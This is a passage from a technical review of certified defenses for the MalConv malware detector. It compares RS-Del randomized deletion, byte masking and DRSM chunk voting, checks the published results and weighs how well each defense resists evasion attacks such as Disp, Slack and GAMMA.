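| Sleipnir2 | No smoothing | 98.9% | None | None |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 0.002% |
| Sleipnir2 | 95% | 97.8% | 13 bytes | 0.005% |
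| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 0.009% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 0.026% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 0.056% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 0.227% |
| VTFeed | No smoothing | 98.9% | None | None |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes | 0.005% |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes | 0.012% |

On Sleipnir2, accuracy barely changes until the deletion probability passes 99.5%. The median radius is at or near its theoretical ceiling in every row, which means MalConv classifies nearly all 4,000 remnants of a typical file the same way. The deletion probability therefore determines the radius almost entirely. Huang and colleagues recommend 99.5% as the best compromise because it lowers accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points.

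The small drop in overall accuracy consists almost entirely of missed malware, because the false alarm rate is fixed at 0.5%. The unsmoothed detector misses 1.8% of the malicious test files, or roughly 125. The smoothed one misses 6.8%, or roughly 470, which is nearly four times as many.

At a 99.9% deletion rate, accuracy falls by another 13 points, and the detector abstains on 3.4% of files. File size may partly explain this. The last column of the table implies that a typical Sleipnir2 file has about 250,000 bytes, so deleting 99.9% leaves about 250, half of one MalConv window. MalConv therefore has to classify inputs shorter than the 500-byte minimum it received in training.

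The main result of the RS-Del work, a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes, comes from Sleipnir2 alone, at a deletion probability of 99.5%. On VTFeed, Huang and colleagues tried deletion probabilities only up to 99%, which cannot certify more than 68 bytes for any file. Every detector they built for VTFeed therefore has zero certified accuracy at 128 bytes, and these experiments do not show what a 99.5% detector would achieve there.

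The paper also understates the loss of accuracy on VTFeed. Its text puts the loss at no more than 7%, but its table shows accuracy falling 12 points, from 98.9% to 86.9%, at a deletion probability of 99%. The 7% figure fits only the detector with a deletion probability of 97%. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, 86.9% accuracy means the detector misses about a quarter of the malware, compared with less than 2% without smoothing. Few vendors would accept that many misses in exchange for a guarantee against 68 edits.

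To show that 128 bytes is a meaningful amount, Huang and colleagues compare it with YARA, a widely used tool that identifies malware by hand-written rules. They ran a commercial vendor's rules on a sample of VTFeed files and found that fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches, so an attacker could defeat most of these rules with an edit of that size. The comparison makes a good case for certificates of 128 bytes, but RS-Del has not produced any on VTFeed.

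### How a detector can work from 0.5% of a file

The accuracy on Sleipnir2 is surprising because deleting 99.5% of a typical file leaves about 1,250 scattered bytes and destroys its text strings, instructions and header fields. Huang and colleagues offer two possible explanations.

The detector takes a vote over 1,000 remnants, so it uses far more of the file than any single remnant contains. The paper argues that even at 99.9% deletion it has access to almost the whole file. This is somewhat optimistic, because at that rate each byte appears in one remnant on average, but 37% of the bytes appear in none. The claim is right at 99.5%, where more than 99% of the bytes appear at least once.

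But coverage can't explain the result. MalConv classifies each remnant separately, without combining their contents, and gives nearly the same answer on every remnant of a typical file. If only some remnants contained the decisive clue, the votes would be split. A near-unanimous vote means that almost any random 0.5% of the file is enough for MalConv to reach the same answer.

Their other explanation is that detection may be easy on these datasets because some signals survive deletion. They suggest file size, byte frequencies, and clues that occur in several places. Size and byte frequencies survive very well. The remnant of a 250,000-byte file is a random sample of about 1,250 bytes, and its length is enough to estimate the file's length to within about 6%. If 30% of the file's bytes are zeros, the share in the remnant will usually be within three percentage points of that.

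Repetition helps much less. Even if a file contains a thousand copies of a four-byte sequence, fewer than one remnant in a million holds an intact copy. Only loose patterns can benefit, such as a long region with an unusual mixture of byte values. The detector probably relies on these coarse statistics, which would also explain its weakness against attacks that add a lot of content.

Coarse statistics can be evidence of malice. For example, malware authors often compress or encrypt their programs to hide the contents, which makes all byte values about equally common. But coarse statistics can also be an accident of how someone assembled the dataset. Raff and colleagues avoided training on benign files from a clean Windows installation and malware from VirusShare because earlier work had shown that models trained on such data learn to recognize "from Microsoft" instead of "benign". Those models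 failed on files from an antivirus company, whereas models trained on the company's files also worked on the Windows and VirusShare files.

Sleipnir2 was built in nearly the same way. Its 300 packages provide more variety than a bare Windows installation, but every benign file still comes from one installed system and every malicious file from VirusShare. Programs on an installed system may differ from files in a malware repository in many ways unrelated to whether they are malicious.

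VTFeed gives some evidence for this suspicion, since both of its classes come from the same feed. Without smoothing, MalConv scores 98.9% on both datasets. At a deletion probability of 99%, smoothing lowers the score by 0.8 points on Sleipnir2 and by 12 points on VTFeed. The typical VTFeed file is about twice as long and keeps about twice as many bytes after deletion, so a shortage of bytes can't explain the difference. Deletion seems to remove many of the clues that separate the two classes in VTFeed, but not those in Sleipnir2.

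The datasets also differ in age, size and variety, so the comparison does not prove that an artefact is responsible. A direct test would train a detector on one dataset and measure its accuracy on the other, as Raff and colleagues did with their two collections. Huang and colleagues report results only for detectors trained and tested on the same dataset. Until someone runs that test, the VTFeed figures are the safer guide to how much accuracy a detector would lose in practice by using deletion.

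### Favoring malicious verdicts

Requiring fewer votes to call a file malicious gives malicious verdicts more protection and benign verdicts less. Huang and colleagues measured this effect on Sleipnir2 with a deletion probability of 99.5% and a false positive rate held at 0.5%.

| Share of votes that makes a file malicious | Missed malware | Median radius, malicious files | Median radius, benign files |
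|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% | 137 bytes | 137 bytes |
| 25% | 6.9% | 275 bytes | 57 bytes |
| 10% | 6.8% | 455 bytes | 20 bytes |
| 5% | 6.6% | 578 bytes | 10 bytes |
| 1% | 7.1% | 582 bytes | 1 byte |
| 0.5% | 6.9% | 506 bytes | 0 bytes |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 5% makes the typical malicious file's radius more than four times larger and barely changes the share of malware missed. Lowering it further to 1% adds only four bytes to that radius and leaves benign files almost unprotected. At 0.5%, the radii for both malicious and benign files are smaller than at 1%.

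The gains stop because MalConv has to become stricter as the threshold falls to keep false alarms at 0.5%, so the typical malicious file receives fewer malicious votes. By the radius formula, a radius of 578 bytes at the 5% threshold requires a malicious vote share of about 99.5%. A radius of 582 bytes at the 1% threshold requires about 95.6%, and 506 bytes at the 0.5% threshold requires about 92.6%.

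Moving the threshold increases the certified radius, but not enough to cover the typical version of any more of the five attacks. The ordinary 137-byte certificate already covers the typical header attacks, HDOS and HField. The next smallest attack, Disp, typically makes about 30 times as many edits as the best radius in the table covers. The larger radius could still matter for header changes of a few hundred bytes.

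### Deleting whole instructions

Deleting machine instructions instead of single bytes hardly affects accuracy. At a deletion probability of 99.5%, the instruction-level detector classifies 96.8% of Sleipnir2 files correctly and has a median radius of 137 instructions or other elements. At 99.9%, its accuracy is 86.1% and its median radius is 689. The byte-level detector's accuracy at that rate is 83.7%, and it abstains on 3.4% of files, compared with 0.2% for the instruction-level detector.

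Huang and colleagues regard the instruction-level guarantee as stronger, but how much stronger depends on how much of a file is code. Their normalized radii imply that a typical file has about 230,000 elements after the disassembler groups its instructions, only slightly fewer than its roughly 250,000 bytes. Most elements are therefore still single bytes, such as stored data and padding.

### Byte masking compared with deletion

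No earlier method certified edit distance, so Huang and colleagues compared RS-Del with byte masking, which certifies only substitutions. They adapted the masking from Levine and Feizi's image scheme, which keeps a fixed number of pixels. Because program files vary too much in length for a fixed number to work, their version keeps a fixed share of each file's bytes.

For a file of n bytes, let p_ab be the share that masking hides. The number of visible bytes, k, is (1 − p_ab) × n, rounded up. If an attacker overwrites r bytes, masking hides all of them with probability C(n−r, k) / C(n, k). The verdict is safe as long as

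μ − 1 + C(n−r, k) / C(n, k) ≥ ν,

where μ is the vote share on the original file and ν is the required share. No simple formula gives the largest r, but the left side never increases as r grows, so a computer can find it quickly by repeatedly halving the range.

This certificate is the same as the one for deletion, except that a ratio of two counts replaces p_del^r. If an attacker changes two bytes of a ten-byte file, masking 80% of the file leaves two bytes visible and hides both altered bytes in 28 of the 45 possible selections, or 62.2%. Deleting each byte independently with probability 80% removes both with probability 0.8², or 64%. Masking is slightly less likely to hide both because the number of hidden bytes is fixed, so hiding one altered byte leaves fewer places for the other. The difference is negligible in files of realistic length.

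Huang and colleagues compared deletion and masking at equal rates on Sleipnir2. Deletion had higher certified accuracy at every radius. At a radius of 128 bytes, it reached 91%, compared with 78% for masking.

Since the two formulas are nearly identical, the gap must come from the base classifier. After masking at 99.5%, an average 500-byte MalConv window contains two or three real bytes and the rest are blanks, while one window in twelve contains no real bytes. After deletion at the same rate, every position in a full window holds a real byte. The blanks also interfered with training because they dominated the updates to MalConv's embedding layer. Huang and colleagues had to limit the size of those updates, and even then training took longer and ended with a higher error than with deletion.

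The comparison therefore shows that deletion suits MalConv better than masking does, but not that masking is inferior with every network. A network designed for sparse input might narrow the gap. According to Huang and colleagues, refinements to the masking certificate would not narrow it. They examined two refinements from later work on images and calculated that one would change the vote bound by at most a tenth of a percentage point, while the other has no effect when there are only two labels.

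Masking can also be used as a defense without a certificate. In *Towards a Practical Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors*, Gibert, Zizzo and Le (2023) hide each byte with a probability of only 20% and take a vote over 100 copies. Their experiments used the 77,119 files of up to 1 MB in BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs from 2019 and 2020, with the newest files in the test set. Clean accuracy was 97.6%, compared with 98.0% for the unsmoothed MalConv.

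Their detector is more robust than the unsmoothed one against three attacks. The table gives the share of altered malware that each detector still recognizes. The ranges cover different attack settings.

| What the attack changes | MalConv alone | With 20% masking |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts about 1 to 4 KB before the first section | 41–52% | 67–74% |
| Adds sections taken from benign programs (GAMMA) | 36–56% | 66–79% |
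| Extends unused space inside the file | 14% | 81% |

At this masking rate no guarantee is possible, even against an attacker who changes a single byte. That byte remains visible in 80% of the copies, so in the worst case it could change 80% of the votes. The benefit is entirely empirical and depends on the attacks used. Gibert and colleagues gave the attacker only the detector's output. The first attack originally uses full knowledge of the network, but they replaced it with one that doesn't, because smoothing makes such knowledge harder to exploit. Their results therefore don't show how masking performs against an attacker who knows the network and has adapted to the defense.

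### Attacks on the smoothed detector

A detector may resist attacks far larger than its certificate covers. For example, Levine and Feizi's image classifier has a median certified radius of 8 pixels, but the attack they tried had to change 31 pixels in a typical image to fool it. To test how far RS-Del's resistance extends, Huang and colleagues ran the five attacks on 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed. They attacked each file five times and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked.

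All these experiments used a deletion probability of 97%, so the certified radius was at most 22 bytes. None tested the 99.5% detector, which has the best certificates, against the attacks. It might do better because it deletes more of what the attacker adds, or worse because it also deletes more of the malware.

The team tested two kinds of attack. In a direct attack, the attacker targets RS-Del itself and adapts to the smoothing. To save computing time, the team used 100 remnants per vote instead of 1,000. In a transferred attack, the attacker prepares the file against the unsmoothed MalConv and submits it to RS-Del. The table gives attack success rates, so lower numbers are better for the defender.

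| Attack and attacker's access | Dataset | No smoothing | RS-Del, direct | RS-Del, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disp, white-box | Sleipnir2 | 73.8% | 56.7% | 0.4% |
| Disp, white-box | VTFeed | 94.1% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Slack, white-box | Sleipnir2 | 57.9% | 85.3% | 2.9% |
| Slack, white-box | VTFeed | 96.0% | 43.9% | 1.0% |
| Disp, black-box | Sleipnir2 | Under 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Disp, black-box | VTFeed | 10.9% | 0% | 0% |
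| HField, black-box | Sleipnir2 | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| HField, black-box | VTFeed | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GAMMA, black-box | Sleipnir2 | 99.2% | 54.1% | 99.6% |
| GAMMA, black-box | VTFeed | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |

The remaining attack, HDOS, never succeeded against either detector. Huang and colleagues write that the two header attacks tend to fall within RS-Del's certificates, which is true of the 99.5% detector. The 97% detector's certificate covers a typical HField attack of 17 bytes but not a typical HDOS attack of 58 bytes, so it does not explain why HDOS never succeeded against that detector.

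Smoothing helps most clearly against Disp. It lowers the success rate of white-box attacks by 17 percentage points on Sleipnir2 and by nearly 20 on VTFeed, although a typical Disp attack makes several hundred times as many edits as the certificate covers. Huang and colleagues describe Disp as an attack with no known defense, so even a partial defense is useful, but the attack still succeeds on more than half of the files. An early version of their paper reported more favorable results, with displacement attacks succeeding 0% of the time against RS-Del and 12.9% of the time against an unprotected detector. The final version includes white-box attacks adapted to smoothing, which are far more effective.

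Transferred Disp and Slack attacks almost never work, apparently because the changes that fool MalConv on a whole file depend on details that deletion destroys. This protects a defender whose detector stays secret, but it helps a vendor little, because an attacker can obtain and study a commercial product. Huang and colleagues point out that this may require only buying a license.

In two cases RS-Del did worse than no defense. It raised the success rate of Slack attacks on Sleipnir2 from 57.9% to 85.3%, and that of GAMMA attacks on VTFeed from 76.2% to 100%. Huang and colleagues suggest that these attacks change so much of the file that they overwhelm the malicious signal, and compare them to a "good word attack" on a spam filter, in which the spammer pads a message with words typical of legitimate mail.

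The explanation fits GAMMA well. GAMMA typically adds 2.1 MB, so a malicious program of 250,000 bytes ends up as only about a tenth of its file. Because deletion treats all bytes alike, the program also makes up about a tenth of each remnant, whatever the deletion probability. If MalConv classifies remnants by coarse statistics, those statistics mostly describe benign software.

Slack is harder to explain this way. It typically changes 34.7 KB, about 14% of a 250,000-byte file, so a large majority of the bytes still belong to the malware. The explanation also doesn't account for VTFeed, where smoothing cut the same attack's success rate by more than half. Something about the dataset or the trained network must also matter, but the experiments do not isolate it.

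GAMMA seems to have the opposite pattern, with smoothing harmful on VTFeed and helpful on Sleipnir2, but the benefit on Sleipnir2 disappears when transferred attacks are included. Attacking RS-Del directly succeeds on 54.1% of the Sleipnir2 files, while preparing the attack against ordinary MalConv and transferring it to RS-Del succeeds on 99.6%. The transferred attack uses less information about RS-Del, so the lower figure reflects a poor search by the direct attack more than any resistance in the detector. A real attacker could use whichever method works, so RS-Del offers essentially no protection against GAMMA on either dataset.

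## DRSM and voting over fixed chunks of a file

With an ordinary majority vote, RS-Del can certify changes of at most 137 bytes, but many attacks change thousands. DRSM (De-Randomized Smoothed MalConv), which Saha and colleagues presented at ICLR 2024, can certify changes of several hundred thousand bytes, provided the attacker overwrites a single contiguous block.

The detector reaches a verdict in four steps.

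1. It reads exactly 2 MB (2,097,152 bytes). It ignores anything beyond that point and fills up a shorter file with zeros.
2. It divides those bytes into n chunks of equal size that do not overlap. DRSM-8, for example, has eight chunks of 262,144 bytes, or 256 KB.
3. A MalConv network labels each chunk malicious or benign without access to the rest of the file.
4. The label with more votes becomes the verdict. A tie counts as malware.

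Saha and colleagues seem to train a separate network for each chunk position, since their published training script takes the position as a setting. During training, every chunk gets the label of the whole file.

Levine and Feizi's image scheme places a band at every possible position, so neighboring bands overlap. For a 2 MB file, this would take about two million runs of the network, whereas DRSM needs only n. This reduction weakens the certificate. If 256 KB windows started at every byte, a two-byte patch would touch about 12.5% of them. With eight separate chunks, the same patch can lie across a boundary and touch two, or 25%.

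### The certificate for one overwritten block

Let w be the width of a chunk and p the size of the patch. A patch no wider than a chunk can lie across one boundary, so it touches at most two chunks, and every further w bytes can bring in one more. The patch therefore touches at most

Δ = ceil(p / w) + 1

chunks, where ceil means rounding up to a whole number. The formula sometimes overcounts. For instance, it gives two chunks for a one-byte patch, which can only lie in one.

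The untouched chunks contain the same bytes as before, so their votes stay the same. As in the image scheme, the proof assumes that every touched chunk voted for the original verdict and that the attacker reverses its vote, which reduces the lead by two each time. With n_m malicious and n_b benign votes, a malicious verdict is safe if

n_m ≥ n_b + 2Δ.

A benign verdict needs n_b > n_m + 2Δ, because a tie would turn it into a malicious one. The guarantee is deterministic.

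Suppose DRSM-8 classifies six chunks of a malware file as malicious and two as benign. A patch of up to 256 KB can reverse two votes, which leaves a 4–4 tie, and DRSM-8 still classifies the file as malware. If the original vote was 5–3, the same patch could make it 3–5, and DRSM-8 would classify the file as benign. The table gives the votes that DRSM-8 needs to withstand larger patches and the certified accuracy that Saha and colleagues measured.

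| Patch size | Chunks touched (Δ) | Votes needed, malicious file | Votes needed, benign file | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 256 KB | 2 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 40.85% |
| Up to 512 KB | 3 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 18.85% |
| Up to 768 KB | 4 | 8 of 8 | Impossible | 3.7% |

Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, prove the same theorem for a detector that fixes the size of its chunks instead of their number. For an attacker who overwrites several separate blocks, they add up the Δ of each block. Two tiny patches in different parts of a file then have a combined Δ of 4, which is the most that DRSM-8 can certify for any file.

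With certificates this large, high certified accuracy on benign files is not purely an advantage. If DRSM-8 certifies a harmless program against a 256 KB patch, it will still classify the program as benign if the patch is malicious code. RS-Del's certificates have the same property, but 137 bytes leave little room for a malicious program. The typical file in Sleipnir2 is about 250,000 bytes long, so an entire malware program could fit inside DRSM-8's certified block.

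### The PACE dataset

Copyright usually prevents researchers from sharing benign programs, so many public malware datasets contain only features extracted from them. A byte-level detector needs the programs themselves, so Saha and colleagues built PACE (Publicly Accessible Collection(s) of Executables), which lists a download address and a hash for each benign file so that others can fetch the same programs. They report 15,568 files in the first version, collected in August 2022, half of them from SourceForge and most of the rest from CNET, Softonic and similar download sites. Their counts for each site add up to 16,568, exactly 1,000 more, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. The second version has 18,500 files, collected in September 2023.

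The team added an equal number of malicious files from VirusShare. They started with a MalConv model trained on EMBER, a collection of 800,000 files from 2017, and trained it further on VTFeed and PACE. All the test files come from PACE.

Before this retraining, they tried a MalConv trained only on EMBER and VTFeed. It classified 98.91% of the VTFeed test files correctly, but it labeled 12.22% of PACE's benign files as malware. That is roughly 1,900 false alarms, and the rate is 24 times the 0.5% that Huang and colleagues allowed in their experiments.

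Saha and colleagues suggest that benign software had changed over time, for example because companies update their programs for newer versions of Windows. This is plausible, but PACE's files also come from different sources than those in the older datasets, and a large collection from download sites may contain many installers that are rare elsewhere. Programs collected in 2022 were also not necessarily new. The example entry they print is the installer for PDFCreator 0.7.0, evidently an early release. The 12.22% figure is good evidence that a detector can fail on unfamiliar benign files, but it does not show how much of the failure is due to the files' age and how much to their origin.

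The same caution applies to DRSM's own results, because its networks were trained and tested on different parts of PACE, so the experiments do not measure performance on an unfamiliar source. PACE also has the same weakness as Sleipnir2, since its benign files and malware come from different places.

### Clean accuracy against certified accuracy

Saha and colleagues trained six versions of DRSM, with 4 to 24 chunks. Clean accuracy falls from 98.18% with four chunks to 90.24% with 24, compared with 98.61% for MalConv on the whole file. Certified accuracy at Δ = 2 rises from 12.2% to 53.97%.

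However, the same Δ covers a patch of 512 KB in DRSM-4 but only 85 KB in DRSM-24. A certificate depends on the patch size only through Δ, so the figures that Saha and colleagues report for each Δ also allow a comparison at equal patch sizes.

| Number of chunks | Chunk size | Clean accuracy | Certified, 80 KB patch | Certified, 250 KB patch | Certified, 500 KB patch | Certified, 750 KB patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
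| 4 | 512 KB | 98.18% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 0% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.79% | 40.85% | 40.85% | 18.85% | 3.7% |
| 12 | 171 KB | 95.88% | 46.21% | 32.9% | 24.21% | 4.25% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.3% | 49.17% | 31.79% | 17.01% | 8.32% |
| 20 | 102 KB | 91.15% | 52.68% | 38.82% | 21.81% | 6.65% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.24% | 53.97% | 45.1% | 21.26% | 8.5% |

Against an 80 KB patch, DRSM certifies more files with each increase in the number of chunks. Against a 250 KB patch, DRSM-8 certifies more files than the versions with 12, 16 or 20 chunks and has higher clean accuracy. Only DRSM-24 certifies more, but it misclassifies over four times as many unaltered files as DRSM-8. DRSM-8 is therefore the most attractive choice if the defender expects patches of about 250 KB.

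In Saha and colleagues' detailed results, certified accuracy against a 200 KB patch ranges from 12.2% to 47.13% across the six versions. They give the range as 37% to 64% in their text, but no version reaches 64% at any patch size.

None of DRSM-4's 12.2% certified accuracy comes from benign files. With four chunks, the strongest possible benign vote is 4–0. Reversing two votes produces a 2–2 tie, which counts as malware, so DRSM-4 can't certify any benign file against a patch of even two bytes. A unanimous malicious vote survives the same attack because the tie still counts as malware. PACE has equal numbers of malicious and benign files. If the test set has the same balance, DRSM-4 certifies about 24% of the malware, and its certified accuracy could never exceed 50%.

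The other versions reach the same limit when Δ is half the number of chunks, so the certified files behind the 3.7% for DRSM-8 and the 4.25% for DRSM-12 at 750 KB are also all malware. Elsewhere in the table, the certified files can include both malware and benign files, in proportions that Saha and colleagues do not report. A vendor worried about evasion would want the figure for malware alone, and by that measure DRSM-4 may compare somewhat better with the other versions than the table suggests.

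### Why smaller chunks cost accuracy

Saha and colleagues say clean accuracy falls because smaller chunks are less likely to contain enough malicious material for a stable prediction. Raff and colleagues had earlier run into the same problem with pieces of up to 10,000 bytes. DRSM's smallest chunks are almost nine times as large, which probably explains why it still works with 24 chunks.

Majority voting adds another difficulty because it limits the influence of any small part of a file, whether that part is an adversarial change or the only evidence of malware. When MalConv classifies a whole file, one revealing region can be enough to detect malware, but DRSM needs at least half of the chunks to be classified as malicious. If 100 KB of malicious code sits inside an otherwise benign 2 MB program, it touches at most two chunks in DRSM-8, and the other six can outvote them.

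The vote also gives every chunk the same weight. MalConv relies heavily on the PE header, but the header normally lies within the first chunk, so it affects only one vote. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding another classification layer on top of the votes, which could improve accuracy.

Less reliable chunks also reduce certified accuracy. To certify malware against a 250 KB patch, DRSM-8 needs 75% of the votes, while DRSM-16 needs 11 of 16, or 69%. DRSM-16 has the lower requirement for benign files too. It still certifies 9 percentage points fewer files, because its votes are more divided.

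These accuracy figures cannot be compared directly with those of RS-Del, because Huang and colleagues measured RS-Del at a fixed false alarm rate of 0.5%, while Saha and colleagues neither fix that rate nor report it for the six versions. Classifying a file as malware when the vote is tied catches more malicious files but also causes more false alarms, and overall accuracy does not show how many more.

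### Insertions shift every later chunk

Saha and colleagues assume an attacker who can modify existing bytes or "add (append or insert) extra bytes" within one contiguous portion of the file, but the certificate covers only some of these attacks.

DRSM's certificate covers appended bytes. If a file is shorter than 2 MB, appended bytes replace padding zeros, which is equivalent to overwriting a block of the padded file. If the file already fills the 2 MB, the detector never reads them. The detector of Gibert and colleagues has no fixed total length, so appended bytes mostly form new chunks. Each new chunk adds a vote instead of reversing an existing one, so the certificate requires a lead of only Δ rather than 2Δ. That lead is strictly enough only when the last chunk was already full, because bytes added to a partly filled chunk can reverse its vote too.

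An insertion in the middle of a file is different because it shifts everything after it while the chunk boundaries stay fixed. In DRSM-8, inserting one byte at the start of a 2 MB file changes the contents of all eight chunks, but the formula gives Δ = 2 for a one-byte change.

A contrived example shows that even a unanimous vote cannot guarantee that the verdict survives a one-byte insertion. Suppose each network labels its chunk by the first byte alone, "malicious" for 1 and "benign" for 0, and each of a file's eight chunks starts with 1 and ends with 0. The vote is 8–0 for malware. If the attacker inserts a 0 at the start of the file, the last byte of each chunk becomes the first byte of the next, so every chunk now starts with 0 and the vote is 8–0 for benign.

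Real networks are unlikely to behave this way, and shifting a 256 KB chunk by one byte leaves nearly all of its content in the same chunk. A longer insertion matters more. If an attacker inserts 256 KB, the contents of each later chunk move to the next position, where a different network may classify them, and the end of a full-length file is no longer read by any network.

Huang and colleagues criticize DRSM for assuming that an attacker is limited to one patch. They write that research on malware evasion does not widely make this assumption and that many published attacks readily break it. They also object to DRSM's fixed input width. Their own detector also discards everything after 2 MB, but it does not need to pad short files.

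In the October 2023 version of the DRSM paper, Saha and colleagues placed an attack that enlarges the DOS header within their threat model because the new bytes are contiguous. In the conference version, they placed it only partly within the model because it can affect other chunks. To address this, they proposed separating the file into its sections and training a different network for each. Gibert and colleagues later extended the certificate to insertions by aligning chunks with sections.

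### Short files consist mostly of padding

Padding every file to 2 MB creates a second problem. A 250,000-byte program fits inside the first chunk of DRSM-8, and the other seven chunks contain only zeros. In DRSM-24, it occupies three chunks and leaves 21 empty.

Saha and colleagues mention padding among their limitations, writing that the model classifies it randomly in most cases and that DRSM "does not take them into consideration". This could mean that empty chunks have no vote, or that they vote like any other chunk, without special treatment. Saha and colleagues do not say which in the paper or in the instructions published with their code.

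If empty chunks do vote, their votes can't vary randomly from file to file, because a trained MalConv always gives the same answer to the same input and all chunks of zeros are identical. "Random" can then only mean that the answer for each position is arbitrary. Training naturally produces arbitrary answers here, because malicious and benign files both contain chunks of zeros and the network can't tell which kind of file such a chunk came from.

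Seven of DRSM-8's votes would then be the same for every file under 256 KB. If five of the seven were malicious, DRSM-8 would flag every such file, including harmless ones. It would also issue a certificate for some of them, since a malicious vote from the file's own chunk would make the count 6–2. The file's own vote would change the verdict only if the seven fixed votes split into three malicious and four benign.

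If empty chunks do not vote, the verdict on a short file makes sense but has little protection. A file that fits in one chunk has only one vote, and any patch could reverse it. For a certificate at Δ = 2, a malicious file would need at least four voting chunks, so in DRSM-8 it would have to be longer than 768 KB. A benign file would need at least five and would have to be longer than 1 MB.

Gibert and colleagues describe the same difficulty in their detector, which splits a file of 10,000 bytes into three chunks of up to 4,096 bytes. Even if all three votes are malicious, a patch that overlaps two chunks can change the verdict. They found that certified accuracy tends to fall as chunks get larger, because small files then have fewer votes.

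### Results against nine attacks

Saha and colleagues ran nine attacks on MalConv and on each version of DRSM. For each model, they drew 200 malicious test files that it had classified correctly. The attacks that change one contiguous block match their threat model, those that change several blocks match it partly, and those that rewrite code throughout the file fall outside it. In the table, "covered" means the certificate applies to edits of that kind when the file has a large enough lead.

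| What the attack changes | Attacker's access | Covered | MalConv | DRSM-4 | DRSM-8 | DRSM-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appends up to 10 KB | White-box | Yes | 82.5% | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| Part of the DOS header | White-box | Yes | 16.5% | 7.5% | 12% | 1% |
| The full DOS header | White-box | Yes | 49.5% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 1% |
| Fields in the PE header | White-box | Usually | 26.5% | 10% | 17% | 1% |
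| Slack space, up to 10 KB | White-box | No | 79.5% | 22.5% | 25.5% | 1% |
| Enlarges the DOS header | White-box | No | 98% | 72% | 78% | 1% |
| Displaces code (Disp) | White-box | No | 89.5% | 42% | 35.5% | 1% |
| Replaces instructions in place (IPR) | White-box | No | 18% | 9.5% | 5% | 1% |
| Adds content from benign programs (GAMMA) | Black-box | No | 24% | 4% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Part of the DOS header | Black-box | Yes | 6% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
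| The full DOS header | Black-box | Yes | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fields in the PE header | Black-box | Usually | 11% | 0% | 4.5% | 0% |

All the DRSM versions resist these attacks better than MalConv does, and DRSM-24 defeats almost all of them. Each of the eight white-box attacks succeeds against DRSM-24 on 1% of the files (two out of 200), possibly the same two each time.

The results for DRSM-4 and DRSM-8 are less reassuring. Saha and colleagues state that even the least robust version improves on MalConv by 26.5% to 87.9%, depending on the attack. But the success rate of attacks that change the full DOS header falls only from 49.5% to 41.5%, a 16% improvement, which is below that range.

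That attack should be among the easiest to resist, because it overwrites bytes near the start of the file and leaves its length unchanged. It can normally reverse only the first chunk's vote. If all eight chunks vote, one reversal can defeat DRSM-8 only when the original vote was a 4–4 tie. If empty chunks do not vote, it can also overturn a one-vote lead, such as 1–0. So at least 41.5% of the malware in this test must have had the narrowest possible margin. This would be expected if many of the files were so short that DRSM was in effect a single MalConv judging the first chunk.

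Header-field attacks succeed more often against DRSM-8 than against DRSM-4. Saha and colleagues suggest this is because the header may extend over more chunks in DRSM-8, but that should be very rare with chunks of 256 KB.

The attack that enlarges the DOS header tests the shifting problem because it displaces later bytes. It succeeds on 72% of files against DRSM-4 and 78% against DRSM-8, and Saha and colleagues suspect that the displacement is the reason. But the same displacement occurs in the versions with 12 and 16 chunks, where the attack succeeds on 12.5% and 2% of files. Shifting alone therefore seems to reverse few votes.

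A simpler explanation is that enlarging the header gives the attacker more room in the first chunk, and one vote decides the verdict on many files. The DRSM-4 results fit this explanation well. About 24% of malware gets the unanimous vote that a certificate requires, which leaves 76% without one, and the attack succeeded on 72%. More chunks spread a short file over more votes, which may be why the later versions resist the attack. The certificate does not cover insertions, but this experiment is weak evidence that attackers can exploit that gap.

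Disp and IPR change code in many places, so the certificate does not protect against them. DRSM still resists them considerably, and DRSM-8 more than halves the success rate of Disp. Saha and colleagues suggest that the edits are spread over several chunks, with too few in each to change its vote. They limited Disp to 1% of the file's size, and a higher limit could let it reach more chunks.

The GAMMA result is weak evidence about DRSM, because the attack succeeded on only 24% of files against the undefended MalConv. Huang and colleagues reached 99.2% with GAMMA on Sleipnir2. Saha and colleagues used a version that uses only the detector's final verdict, not its scores, which makes the search harder.

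The DRSM paper also compares its method with an earlier defense, a MalConv whose final layer has no negative weights. This model can't use evidence that a file is benign, so added benign content should not help an attacker. Its clean accuracy is only 88.36%, and GAMMA succeeded against it 45.5% of the time, more often than against ordinary MalConv. However, enlarging the DOS header succeeded on 26.5% of files, far fewer than with DRSM-4 or DRSM-8.

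The 1% figure for DRSM-24 excludes malware that the model misses without any attack, and the model misclassifies almost one unaltered file in ten. Saha and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the vote by altering every chunk. This attack would require knowing the chunk size and finding bytes to change in each chunk, which they consider "challenging but not infeasible". Their white-box attacks use the internals of the individual networks but do not optimize against the vote as a whole. In later tests by Ponte and colleagues, a chunk-voting MalConv scored worse for robustness than MalConv alone (0.11 against 0.18).

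## Aligning chunks to file sections so that inserted content is covered

DRSM's certificate does not cover bytes inserted in the middle of a file. Gibert and colleagues close most of this gap by starting a new chunk at each section of the program, so content inserted between two sections does not change the chunks of either section.

The method extends a 2023 workshop paper by Gibert, Zizzo and Le, *Certified robustness of static deep learning-based malware detectors*, which split files into fixed-size chunks and certified the vote against overwritten blocks and appended bytes. The 2024 paper adds the alignment step, a certificate for content inserted inside the file, and tests on three networks.

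### One network for all chunks

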